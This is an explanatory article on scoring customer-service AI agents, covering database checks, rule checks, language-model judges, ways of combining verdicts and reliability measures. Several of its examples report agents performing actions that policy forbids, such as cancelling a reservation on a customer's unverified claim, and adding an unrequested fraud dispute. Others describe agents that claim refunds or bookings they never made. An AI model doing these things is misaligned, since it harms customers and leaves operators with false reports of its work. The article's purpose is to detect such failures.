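# Scoring AI agents that use tools and hold conversations: combining judges and assigning blame for failures

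## What is scored when an agent talks to a user and calls tools

An AI agent for customer service is a language model plus the software that lets it call tools and hold a conversation. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. Because some calls change real records, an evaluator has to check more than the agent's replies. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a Salesforce test of business agents, gives the example of an agent that claims to have issued a refund but never calls the refund tool. A score for how helpful the agent sounds would miss this failure.

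Developers look for such faults by staging conversations before the agent serves real customers. An episode is one staged conversation, from the first message to the last, and its trajectory is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results. Most evaluators use several methods to decide whether an episode went well: a program that inspects the database, a program that tests the trajectory for fixed conditions, and often a second language model that acts as a judge. These methods can give conflicting results for the same episode, and even when they all indicate failure, the cause may remain unclear.

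### The parts of a test

The model produces text, which is either a message to the customer or a request to run a tool. The harness, the software around the model, passes messages to it, runs its tool calls and records what happens. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The harness matters because the same model can behave differently with different tools or when different software routes its requests, as Banerjee and colleagues note.

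The agent's tools work on a database, which the test software resets before each episode. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a public test of customer-service agents, includes an airline database with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has six tools that read from this database and six that write to it. It also has a policy document, which contains the rules it must follow, such as when a customer may cancel a ticket.

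A second language model, the simulated user, plays the customer. It follows a private instruction describing what the customer wants and writes each turn in reply to the agent's last message. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, the conversation ends when the simulated user emits a stop marker, or after 30 turns or 1,200 seconds. Some tests also give the simulated user tools. In the telecom part of τ²-bench, it can switch airplane mode on and off on a mock phone while the agent tries to repair the connection. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study from the telephony company Dialpad, gave the simulated user no tools, so that every tool call in the record had to be the agent's.

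The task specification ties these parts together. It fixes the starting records, the customer's instruction and the conditions for success. The evaluator then applies those conditions with one or more of three instruments:

- A final-state check is a program that compares the database after the episode with the state the task calls for.
- A rule check is a program that tests the trajectory for a fixed condition, such as one call coming before another.
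- A judge is a language model that gives a verdict or a score on the episode.

Test designers differ in what they give a judge. Banerjee and colleagues give theirs only the customer's instruction and the agent's visible replies. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, also provides the tool calls and their results.

| Part | Has access to | Has no access to |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Policy document, conversation, tool descriptions, results of its own calls | Rest of the database, the customer's private instruction, the conditions for success |
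| Simulated user without tools | Its private instruction, the agent's messages | The agent's tool calls and their results, the database |
| Final-state check | Database after the episode, expected database | The conversation |
| Rule check | The parts of the trajectory that its condition names | Everything else |
| Judge of Banerjee and colleagues | Customer's instruction, the agent's messages | Tool calls, tool results, database |
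| Im's basic judge | Customer's instruction, messages, tool calls, tool results | Policy document, expected database |

A simulated user without tools cannot check whether the agent did what it reports, or whether the policy allowed it. It will thank the agent for a forbidden action as readily as for an allowed one, so a friendly ending in a transcript is weak evidence that the agent handled the request correctly.

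### One cancelled booking

An episode that Im recorded on the airline part of τ²-bench shows how far the instruments can diverge. A customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation and says the airline has already approved the cancellation. The customer booked more than 24 hours earlier, outside the policy's cancellation window, and nothing in the conversation establishes any other ground for cancelling. The agent should refuse. Instead it calls `cancel_reservation`, the database records the cancellation, and the conversation ends politely.

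This episode fails the final-state check because the reservation should still stand in the database, but the judge passes it. The rule check compares whether the task required any change to the database with whether a change went through, and it reports a write that should not have happened. Im calls this error a premature commitment.

The two rejections provide different information. The final-state check would also have returned a fail if the agent had changed the passenger's name or booked a second flight, so its result doesn't identify the error. The rule check identifies the type of error, but it tests only whether a write took place. On a task that did call for a cancellation, it would accept an agent that cancelled the wrong reservation. The judge's input included the call to `cancel_reservation` but not the rule that forbade it, though this omission may not fully explain the verdict.

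### Outcome and procedure

Anthropic defines the outcome of an episode as the final state of the environment. In its example of a flight-booking agent, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, regardless of whether the agent says it booked the flight. Banerjee and colleagues also include the result that the agent communicates to the customer. Procedure covers which tools the agent called, with what arguments and in what order, and which confirmations or disclosures it gave on the way to the outcome.

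In the cancelled booking, the agent's steps and the final state are both wrong, since the agent took a step the policy forbids and left a record that should not exist. Suppose instead that the customer had booked only twenty hours before the cancellation, so the policy allowed it, but the agent cancelled without looking up the booking date. The database would match the expected state and the episode would pass the final-state check, even though the agent was only lucky. If it handles the next customer the same way, it may cancel a booking that it should have left alone.

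A bank has further reasons to care about procedure. *CXBench* (2026), which tests agents in regulated customer service, gives each episode separate outcome and process verdicts. For a disputed card payment, the outcome checker inspects whether the agent filed a dispute with the right transaction and details. The process grader checks whether the agent gave the required disclosures before filing, so two episodes with identical records can receive different process verdicts.

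Episodes with correct records and faulty steps also occur in practice. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a program that searches trajectories for breaches of written rules, including trajectories with a perfect τ²-bench score. One common breach was combining text for the customer with a tool call in the same message, which the rules of that test forbid. In another, the agent did arithmetic in prose instead of calling the calculator tool. Neither breach necessarily harms the customer, and the paper's example sum ($248 + $259 = $507) is correct. Breaches of procedure vary in seriousness, from omitting a disclosure that the law may require to breaking a formatting rule that only the test's designers would notice.

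Banerjee and colleagues show the reverse case, in which the agent ran a $15.50 checkout twice. The checks on its reply, the required calls and their order all passed. Only the comparison of records exposed the duplicate, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

### False passes and false fails

An evaluator gives a false pass when it accepts an episode that a fuller check or a human reviewer rejects, and a false fail when it rejects an episode that the agent handled correctly.

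| | Agent handled the episode correctly | Agent did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator accepts** | Correct pass | False pass |
| **Evaluator rejects** | False fail | Correct fail |

The judge's verdict on the cancelled booking belongs in the upper right cell, and the other two verdicts belong in the lower right. A team that relies on an evaluator with many false passes may release an agent that cancels bookings it should not touch. False fails lead engineers to fix behaviour that was already sound, and can make a good agent look worse than a cautious one.

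Sorting an episode into one of these cells requires a reference that is better informed than the evaluator being tested, and people sometimes disagree about which reference to use. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench after finding a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better solution than the task's designers had intended. This was a false fail if judged by the customer's interest, but an airline that wanted the loophole closed might call the verdict correct.

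### Three kinds of combination

Each scoring method misses something, so evaluators usually use more than one. Composite judging means scoring an episode by combining several judges, checks or criteria into one result or a profile of results. The term covers three practices, and Laskar and colleagues used all of them on one set of 500 customer-support scenarios.

A program checked whether the agent had called every required tool, whether it had called a tool outside its toolkit without recovering, and whether the conversation had reached an end. Language-model judges then assessed what the program could not, such as whether the agent was right to refuse a request or hand it to a human. Ministral-8B, a small open model, passed the program's checks in 86.8% of episodes but satisfied the judges in only 10.8% on average. Most of this gap exists because the program tests so little, and an agent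 can call all the right tools and still mishandle the customer. The two methods were also not fully independent, because the judges were told of any hard failure the program had found.

Each judge rated task completion, adherence to the workflow, correct use of tools, compliance with guardrails, quality of communication and efficiency, and flagged any action that the agent claimed but had not performed. A fixed formula turned these ratings into a verdict. To pass, an episode needed an acceptable ending, at least 4 out of 5 for both workflow and guardrails, no falsely claimed action and no hard failure from the program. The formula did not include the ratings for tool use, communication and efficiency, so an episode could pass with poor marks on all three.

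Five language models judged every transcript using the same questions. All five ranked GPT-5.4 first among the 17 models tested, but the share of its episodes they passed ranged from 33.8% with the strictest judge to 58.6% with the most lenient. Pairs of judges agreed on pass or fail with an average Cohen's κ of 0.524, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A team could have used any of the five judges to pick the top model, but its estimate of how often its agent succeeds would have depended heavily on which judge it used.

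These practices address different weaknesses. A database comparison adds facts that the transcript may lack. A longer list of criteria points a judge to things it might otherwise miss, but gives it no new facts. Using more judges on the same criterion can average out individual errors, but not an error they all make, such as missing the forbidden cancellation in the polite airline conversation.

### Combining verdicts and assigning blame

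Evaluators disagree about what to do once the verdicts are in. One school uses gates: a single failed check fails the whole episode, whatever the other scores. Banerjee and colleagues write each check as a 1 or a 0 and multiply them, so that, in their words, "a persuasive reply cannot offset a missing transaction". The alternative is a weighted sum. In *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants on mobile phones, the score for a task is

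S = λ · S_rule + (1 − λ) · S_LLM,

where S_rule comes from deterministic checks, S_LLM comes from a judge, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. If the program gives the cancelled booking 0 and the judge gives it 1, multiplication yields 0, while a weighted sum with λ at 0.5 yields 0.5, half marks for an act the policy forbids. *KnowU-Bench* avoids this result on tasks that a program can check completely, where λ is 1, and shifts weight to the judge only as a task depends more on personal preference.

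Each added gate is another chance to fail a correct episode. If ten checks each independently reject 2% of correct episodes, about 18% of correct episodes fail. Some evaluators avoid the choice by publishing separate results, and Banerjee and colleagues report these alongside their strict score. A company using separate results still has to decide whether to release the agent.

The other dispute is about attribution, which means deciding which part of the system caused a failure. In the cancelled booking, the most obvious possible cause is the model, which may have misapplied the rule or accepted the customer's claim of prior approval. But the harness could have dropped the booking date from the text it passed to the model. The cancellation tool could also be at fault, because it carried out a request that the airline's policy forbids, whereas the tools in *CRM-Agent-Bench* can return a business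 rejection. A simulated user can depart from its instruction, and a task's answer key can be wrong. A fail from the final-state check could have any of these causes.

Evaluators have to decide which episodes count before they can score an agent. Banerjee and colleagues divide the number of successful episodes by the number that received a valid grade. They exclude failures of the test infrastructure but count failures they attribute to the model, such as calls to tools that do not exist. Suppose 100 episodes produce 72 successes and 10 crashes. The agent scores 80% if the infrastructure caused the crashes and 72% if the agent caused them. Their published runs had no such exclusions, so the rule did not change their figures, but a team with a less stable test system would have to justify every exclusion.

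A simple pass rate has no such exclusions. It counts every failure against the agent, including those the test's designers caused, as when an agent follows the rules but fails because the answer key is wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on the predecessor of the airline test described above, lists 24 of that test's 50 tasks as having known problems, including incorrect answer keys, contradictions in the policy and ambiguous descriptions.

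## Scoring the final state of the database

Evaluators who score by results rely on the final-state check, which compares the database with its expected state and ignores most of what happened during the conversation. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, describes Microsoft's version as grading agents "on the records they leave behind, not the sentences they generate".

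This method is repeatable. Comparing the same two databases gives the same verdict every time, whereas Laskar and colleagues' five judges often disagreed about the same episode. The comparison also costs almost nothing, because it needs no call to a language model. Barres and colleagues estimated that running every τ²-bench task once cost about $40 with GPT-4.1 as both agent and simulated user, and nearly all of that paid for the conversations.

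The agent's wording doesn't affect the score, so a curt agent and a charming one score the same if both issued the right refund. The agent can also take any valid route to the correct final records. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents ThinkingBox-Bench, a Microsoft test with 507 business tasks, in which agents may look up records in any order, recover from a failed call or ask an extra question, as long as the final records are right. The same comparison catches changes that nobody asked for, such as a duplicate ticket or an edit to another customer's order. A rule check would find these only if its designer had anticipated each one.

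Developers can also use an automatic verdict as a training reward. When Li and colleagues used theirs to further train Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, its success rate rose from 51.70% to 60.78%.

### How τ-bench scores an episode

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, applied the method to conversations in two settings, a shop and an airline. An episode in the shop runs as follows:

1. The test software loads the starting records, which cover 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders.
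2. The simulated user receives its private instruction, which the designers word so that, together with the shop's policy, it leads to a single correct result. The agent has to find out what the customer wants by asking.
3. The agent talks to the customer and calls tools, some of which change the database.
4. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the goal state that the designers annotated for the task.
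5. A further check tests whether the agent's messages contained the information the customer needed.

Suppose a customer wants to return a keyboard and a pair of headphones and to know the total refund, which is $184. The goal state contains a return request for both items, and the required information is the refund amount. An agent passes if it returns both items, in either order, and states the amount. It fails if it returns only the keyboard, even if it quotes $184, or if it returns both items but never states the amount.

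The airline and retail parts of τ²-bench still use this pair of checks. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) gives the condition for a pass as satisfying both, which amounts to

r = r_DB · r_info,

where each factor is 1 or 0. The second factor is there because some requests leave no mark on the records. If a customer only wants to know when a flight departs, the database looks the same after a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer.

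### What τ²-bench added

In τ-bench the simulated customer can only talk, but in the telecom domain of τ²-bench the customer also has 30 tools for a mock phone, half for reading and half for changing settings. The agent has 13 tools for the phone company's records. The final state therefore spans two databases, and the agent can read or change the phone's database only by telling the customer what to do. For example, the agent can enable roaming on the line, but if the phone is in airplane mode, the customer has to switch that off.

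In the telecom tasks, a program tests particular conditions, such as whether the phone's service status is "connected", instead of comparing the database with a complete target. Barres and colleagues built the tasks from small faults, each with separate functions to cause it, repair it and test for the repair. They combined these faults into 2,285 tasks and used 114 of them. Their software confirmed that each task passes once all the repairs are made and not before, so every task is solvable and an agent that does nothing fails.

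τ²-bench allows five types of check, and the designer chooses which ones apply to each task:

| Check | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|
| Database check | The records match the goal state |
| Status assertion | A named condition holds in the final state, such as a working connection |
| Communication check | The agent gave the customer the required information |
| Action matching | Every call in the reference solution appears in the trajectory |
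| Natural-language assertion | A written description is true of the episode, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue" |

Action matching and natural-language assertions lose some of the advantages of scoring by results. Action matching fails an agent that took a different valid route, and natural-language assertions need a judge to interpret them. The telecom domain uses only status assertions, all of which must hold.

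### One success and repeated success

A single trial can mislead, because an agent may pass a task once and fail it on the next run. Evaluators use two measures for repeated trials. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent has the same chance p on each independent trial of a task, then

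pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k.

An agent that passes each trial with probability p = 0.8 has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of passing four trials in a row and a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) of passing at least one of the four. With a single trial (k = 1), the two measures are identical.

The evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate both measures from n trials with c successes. The standard estimates are

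pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all tasks, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The first formula gives the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 trials there are 210 groups of four, and 70 of them are all successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. This is lower than 41% because raising an observed success rate to the fourth power overstates reliability, on average, when trials are few. The estimate of pass@4 is 100%, since two failures cannot fill a group of four.

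Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k. An agent with an 80% chance of solving each task has a pass^4 of 41%, while one that always solves eight tasks in ten and never solves the other two has a pass^4 of 80%. Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times and found that real agents fall between these extremes. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.50% of single trials and had a pass^20 of 47.53%. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%, so most of its successes came from tasks it solves dependably. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once but only 10.93% all 20 times.

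pass@k suits work in which someone can pick out the good attempt and discard the others, as a programmer can with code that has tests. A company can't issue a refund four times and keep the best one. For customer service pass^k is the more relevant of the two, though each customer meets the agent only once, and the single-trial rate is still the better estimate of how many customers it serves correctly.

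### How current models score

When τ-bench appeared, GPT-4o passed fewer than half of its tasks, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. Sierra, the company behind the τ tests, has since added a banking domain and a version for spoken conversation. The recent scores below are all single-trial success rates. Some come from two leaderboards, *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* and *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. The others come from *τ²-Bench: Airline*, published by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, and from Sierra's *τ-voice*, which covers speech.

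| Domain | Earlier score | Recent score |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 56%, GPT-4.1 (June 2025) | 80.0%, GPT-5.1 (November 2026) |
| Telecom | 34%, GPT-4.1 (June 2025) | 99.1%, JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 (November 2026) |
| Banking | 25.5%, GPT-5.2 (March 2026) | 51.3%, Qwen3.8 Max (December 2026) |
| Voice | 30%, gpt-realtime-1.0 (August 2025) | 67%, an xAI model (about eight months later) |

The telecom test no longer separates the best models, as the top three are within 0.3 points of one another. An agent that passes 99.1% of its episodes can have had false fails in at most 0.9% of them, but its score doesn't show how many of the passes were false.

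The airline score is harder to interpret. OpenRouter runs the test to compare providers, not to find the most capable model, so stronger agents may exist. Faulty answer keys may also explain some of the missing 20 points. Sierra's latest release, τ³-bench, includes corrections from users of the existing domains, so its scores may not be comparable with earlier ones.

Banking is the hardest domain for current models. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* describes a collection of 698 documents that the agent has to search for products, procedures and internal rules. The average task draws on 18.6 of them and takes 9.5 tool calls. At launch, success reached only about 40% even when Sierra gave the agent the relevant documents, so finding them is only part of the difficulty. Sierra later measured GPT-5.5 at 37.4% on single trials and 20.6% on pass^4. Another common error was to carry out the expected actions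 and then add something the customer had not authorised, such as a fraud dispute alongside a card replacement. A database comparison counts the extra record as an error, even if it looked helpful in the conversation.

### A verifier and a judge on the same 120 tasks

The advantage of checking state directly can be measured by having people assess the same episodes. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for agents that operate desktop software through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Human annotators, a language-model judge and a hard-coded verifier assessed the same 120 completed runs. The verifier, a program that inspects files, settings and other application data after the run, used the same checklist for each task as the judge.

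The verifier matched the human verdict on 113 tasks (94%) and the judge on 95 (79%). The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, where the verifier agreed with humans 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. Small differences per item grow at the task level because one wrong item can flip a task's verdict between pass and fail.

The judge worked from the agent's log and screenshots. It picked the steps most likely to contain evidence, examined the screenshots from those steps, and could request more. Many of the errors that mattered were almost invisible in the screenshots. An agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells, or change a field inside a partly collapsed panel. In a terminal, the decisive line may have scrolled off the screen. The verifier reads the contents of each cell from the spreadsheet program or the saved file rather than inferring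 them from pixels.

This is strong evidence that access to the application state improves scoring, but weaker evidence that programs score better than language models. The judge did not receive the data that the verifier read, and it might have done better with them. The tasks also favoured the verifier, since Wei and colleagues had left out 17 generated tasks that a program could not fully check, such as one requiring a diagram in which an arrow visibly connects two particular boxes.

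The verifier programs also needed repairs. Before the final version, Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the verifiers' results with those of a language-model evaluator. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the verifiers were wrong on 76 of these. An automatic procedure fixed 68 of the 76. On the 120 human-assessed tasks, the verifiers' agreement with people rose from 85.2% before the repairs to 94.1% after them. Without the repairs, their lead over the judge would have been much smaller. Although the language model was less accurate overall, it helped find bugs in the verifiers.

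Wei and colleagues also give partial credit, which τ²-bench does not. GPT-5.4 satisfied 88.4% of the checks on an average task but completed only 68.3% of tasks in full. Engineers can use the first figure to see how close the agent came, but an agent can pass most of the checks on a task and still fail the customer by sending a refund to the wrong card.

### What a goal state costs and misses

Someone has to decide the correct result of every task before the agent runs. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that new domains still depend heavily on human experts. Their task generator reduces the work per task, but people must refine the tools, policy and faults it combines. Li and colleagues' reviewers inspected all 507 cases by hand. Each case has a single goal state, so the test excludes requests with several defensible resolutions, such as a complaint that an employee could settle with either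 a voucher or a partial refund.

A deployed service has no goal states, because real customers don't come with a private instruction and nobody has annotated how their records should look afterwards. The company can test for conditions that should always hold, such as no order being refunded twice, but this doesn't show whether a particular customer should have received a refund. It can also turn past cases into tests, as Li and colleagues did with confidential support cases from businesses, replacing the real records with synthetic ones. Such tests help before release, but they don't score live conversations.

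Even when the goal state is correct, comparing the final database with it checks only what reaches the database. In 477 of Li and colleagues' 507 tasks, the agent's final message doesn't affect the verdict, so an agent can make the right change, describe it wrongly to the customer and still pass. They accept this because using a judge on every task would bring back the variation between verdicts that they wanted to avoid. They use a judge in the other 30 tasks, for requirements such as keeping a hotel's confidential classification from the customer.

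Refusals create a similar problem. When the policy forbids a request, the goal state is often the same as the starting state. In those cases, the database check gives the same result for an agent that explains the rule correctly as for one that invents a rule or stops responding.

An agent can also follow an improper procedure and still leave the database correct, as in the lucky cancellation described earlier. Some procedural errors do change the final state, however. In one of Sierra's banking tasks, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, and an agent that handles these requests in the wrong order leaves the database in the wrong state.

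## Having language models rate the conversation

A language-model judge can score episodes that a final-state check cannot, because nobody has to specify the correct final database in advance. If an employee could settle a complaint with either a voucher or a partial refund, the judge can accept both. If the policy forbids a request, the judge can distinguish an agent that explained the actual rule from one that invented a rule, even though both left the records unchanged.

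A judge can also assess tone, clarity and honesty. Laskar and colleagues use theirs to check whether the agent was concise, avoided repeating itself and asked one question at a time, which comparing databases could not show.

These abilities matter most on live traffic, where there are no goal states. A company can run the same prompt over as many real conversations as it can afford. Laskar and colleagues note that companies may use judges to make release decisions, filter training data and monitor live agents, and they warn that the judge's blind spots affect each of these uses.

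A judge can also give credit to an agent that reaches a good result by an unexpected route. *MCPEval* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), from Salesforce, tested ten models on 676 automatically written tasks. A program compared each model's tool calls with GPT-4.1's on the same tasks, and a judge rated the quality of the work. OpenAI's o3 came sixth in the tool-call comparison, with 65.2%, but the judge gave its final results 94.9%, the highest score of any model. Liu and colleagues suggest that o3 solved the tasks well but differently from GPT-4.1. An over-generous judge would produce the same gap, so we can't tell from these figures which score was right.

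### Building a rubric judge

A rubric judge rates an episode against written criteria. Its designer chooses the judge's input, criteria, scale and output format, and the evidence required to support a score. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), an Accenture test with 104 tasks and 250 tools, differs from the Salesforce and Dialpad teams' work in these choices. The "MCP" in both benchmark names stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to tools. In both tests, the agent works through one written request instead of talking to a simulated user.

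| | Wang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Laskar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge receives** | Casual and precise versions of the task, analysis of how the tool calls depend on one another, final answer, summary of the trajectory, list of tools | Trajectory and final answer | Policy and workflow, goal and success criteria, list of tools, full conversation with tool calls, findings of a rule check |
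| **Criteria** | Task completion (fulfilment, grounding in tool results); tool use (choice of tools, accuracy of arguments); planning (respect for dependencies, efficiency) | Trajectory (planning, execution flow, tool use, adaptability, efficiency, awareness of context); result (coverage of requirements, accuracy, completeness, usefulness) | Task completion, workflow, tool use, guardrails, communication, efficiency, falsely claimed actions |
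| **Scale** | 1 to 10 | 0 to 1 | Five named outcomes for task completion, 1 to 5 for the other ratings, yes or no for false claims |
| **Combination** | Averages | Separate scores for trajectory and result | Minimum ratings |

In one *MCP-Bench* task, the user asks for a week of hiking and camping that starts and ends in Denver, with driving times, park alerts, campsites and a weather forecast for each day. Many itineraries would be acceptable and the forecast changes, so a stored answer would be of little use, and the benchmark uses a judge instead. The agent sees only the user's conversational request, while the judge also sees a precise version of the task and an analysis of which tool calls depend on the results of others.

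Laskar and colleagues also gave their judge a list of success criteria that the agent never saw. Neither team had to prepare a goal database for its judge, but both gave the judge a written account of what a good run should achieve. Live traffic has no such account, so the judge would have to infer from the conversation what the customer wanted. Test scores may therefore overstate how well the same judge would work after release.

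Some tools return very long outputs, so Wang and colleagues give their judge a summary of the trajectory. The judge therefore can't notice an error in a detail that the summary left out.

Criteria need clear boundaries, or two careful judges will apply them differently. The Dialpad prompt counts an action as falsely claimed when the agent claims to have done something, as in "I've booked" or "I've cancelled", without a successful tool call to support it. Announcing a transfer to a human doesn't count unless the agent has a transfer tool. A tool call that visibly fails counts as an error in tool use, not as a false claim. The prompt also instructs the judge to score each criterion independently, so that a high rating on one doesn't raise the others.

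Even with shared definitions, judges can use the same scale differently. In the Dialpad study, Gemma-4-31B gave episodes an average of 3.03 out of 5 for following the workflow, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 2.33. An episode needs at least 4 on this criterion to pass, so whether it passes can depend on how lenient the judge is.

To make scores easier to check, Wang and colleagues instruct their judge to use only observable evidence from the task, the final answer and the trajectory, and to score in proportion to how much the agent achieved. Laskar and colleagues require an explanation of two to four sentences that cites specific turns of the conversation, so a reviewer can check whether those turns support the score. The judge returns its ratings as JSON, a structured text format, so that a program can read them and apply the pass formula.

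### Evidence from a program, and a fairness rule

The Dialpad judge receives the conversation along with the findings of the rule check described earlier. A program can reliably detect a missing tool call, so the judge can focus on matters that need interpretation.

The prompt also includes a rule that the judge may assess the agent only on information in the agent's instructions or tool results. A language model simulates the company's tools in this test, so the agent may never receive a fact that the success criteria assume. For example, the criteria might call for offering a loyalty discount when no tool result mentions that the customer belongs to the loyalty scheme. In that case, the judge must not lower the ratings for workflow or tool use because the agent didn't offer the discount.

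The rule protects those two ratings, but the episode can still fail. The judge still scores task completion by the outcome and notes the missing fact in its explanation. If it rates the outcome a partial success or a failure, the episode doesn't pass, because a pass requires an acceptable ending. An engineer who looks only at the pass rate would count a flaw in the test against the agent.

### Shuffling the rubric

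A judge's scores can change when the same criteria appear in a different order. To reduce this effect, Wang and colleagues shuffle the three main criteria and the parts within each, without changing the wording. They create five shuffled versions for each task, have the judge score each one separately, and average the scores.

They tested the procedure on 50 tasks with three different models as judges. For each task they calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the three judges' scores divided by their mean. Scores of 6, 7 and 8, for example, give a coefficient of about 12%. Shuffling and averaging reduced the mean coefficient from 16.8% to 15.1%. Three people also reviewed the scores and rated their agreement as 0 (disagree), 1 (partly agree) or 2 (fully agree). Their average rating rose from 1.24 to 1.43.

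The improvement is modest for five times as many calls to the judge. Since the test introduced shuffling and averaging together, it doesn't show how much the shuffling contributed. Five scorings with the criteria in a fixed order might have reduced the variation just as much. The reviewers also saw the judge's scores before giving their opinion, which may have made them more likely to agree than if they had scored the tasks themselves.

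### What a weighted average assumes

The usual way to turn several ratings into one score is a weighted average:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where sᵢ is the rating on criterion i, wᵢ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, this is the ordinary mean.

The formula assumes that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another at a fixed rate. If two criteria have equal weight, gaining a point on one cancels losing a point on the other. It also assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale, so improving from 1 to 2 counts as much as improving from 4 to 5.

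Suppose one agent gets 5 out of 5 for workflow, tool use, communication and efficiency, but 1 for guardrails because it gave a caller another customer's address. Its mean is 4.2, so averaging ranks it above a second agent that gets 4 on everything. Laskar and colleagues use minimum ratings, which would fail the first agent and could pass the second.

Overall scores on the *MCP-Bench* leaderboard match an equal average of four parts: the judge's three main scores and a program's score for well-formed tool calls, meaning that the tools existed, the arguments had the right format and the calls ran without errors. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model tested, got 0.28 for task completion, 0.33 for tool use and 0.18 for planning, but its 0.92 for well-formed calls lifted its overall score to 0.43. More than half of that total came from making calls that worked, whether or not they helped the user.

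When Liu and colleagues compare an agent's tool calls with the reference, they give a weight of 0.4 to the tool names, 0.4 to the arguments and 0.2 to the order. An agent that made all the right calls with the right arguments, but got no credit for their order, would score 0.8. That score may be fair when the agent is looking up sports results, but it would be far too generous at a bank, where an agent has to verify a customer's identity before it reads out the account details.

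An average can also include ratings that carry no information. The Dialpad prompt tells the judge to give 5 for guardrails whenever a scenario doesn't test any. This is harmless when the rating only has to reach a minimum, but it would raise an average even though the agent did nothing to earn it. The default probably partly explains why guardrails received the highest ratings in that study. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.68 for guardrails and just under 4.0 across all five numerical ratings, yet it passed only 45.0% of its episodes on average.

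Averages are more appropriate when strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. A hiking plan that lacks one night's forecast is still mostly useful, and a slightly slow conversation may be acceptable if it gives a clearer explanation. Averages also show small improvements that a pass-or-fail score would hide. Wang and colleagues publish the separate ratings alongside the average, so readers can see which strengths produced it.

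### Judges that investigate

A rubric judge can use only the material it receives. If the transcript shows that the agent cancelled a booking but not when the customer made it, the judge has to guess whether the policy allowed the cancellation. A judge with tools could look up the date, an approach researchers call agent-as-a-judge.

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write an ordinary judge as ŷ = J(x, C). Here x is the thing under evaluation, such as an episode, C is the supplied context, such as a rubric or policy document, and ŷ is the verdict. Their definition of an investigating judge replaces this single step with a loop:

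1. The judge starts with the episode and any initial context, which together form the state s₀.
2. It selects a check, aₜ, such as looking up the booking.
3. It receives a result, oₜ, such as a booking date three days before the cancellation.
4. It adds the result to what it already knows, which gives the new state sₜ₊₁, and either selects another check or stops.
5. It bases the verdict ŷ on the final state, s_T.

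In symbols, aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ), oₜ = Ω(aₜ), sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ) and ŷ = g(s_T). The policy π determines the next check aₜ, Ω returns its result oₜ, u updates the state sₜ, and g produces the verdict ŷ from the final state s_T. The designer can fix the sequence of checks in advance or let the judge choose each one based on earlier results.

A check can open a file, query a database, run code, search the web or have another judge examine a particular claim. To meet the definition, at least one check must obtain new evidence, verify something specific or reconsider a judgment in light of another check's findings. The results must also count toward the verdict. Asking five models for an overall score and taking a vote doesn't qualify, even if their prompts assign them different roles.

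In the cancelled booking described earlier, an investigating judge could have looked up both the booking date and the cancellation rule. It would have needed only permission to read the records and the policy, not a goal state. This makes the approach attractive when the facts are available but nobody has written down the correct result.

### AJ-Bench

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools make judges more accurate. They collected 516 trajectories from 155 tasks in web search, file systems, databases and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's recorded actions to recreate the computer's final state, which the judge could inspect before deciding whether the agent had succeeded.

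Verification scripts provided the correct answers for the file and database runs, and people checked the results. People also inspected every office run. The answers for the search tasks came partly from human annotators and partly from a vote among six language models, so they are a weaker reference.

Shi and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the runs accepted by the judge that were really successful, and recall is the share of successful runs that the judge accepted. If these are P and R, then

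F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The main comparison is between two models with tools and the same models when they could only read. The table also includes Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools. All scores are averages over three runs, multiplied by 100.

| Type of run | GPT-5 mini, reading | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, reading | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools | Gemini 3 Pro, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
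| Broad web search | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 | 72.7 |
| Deep web search | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 | 81.3 |
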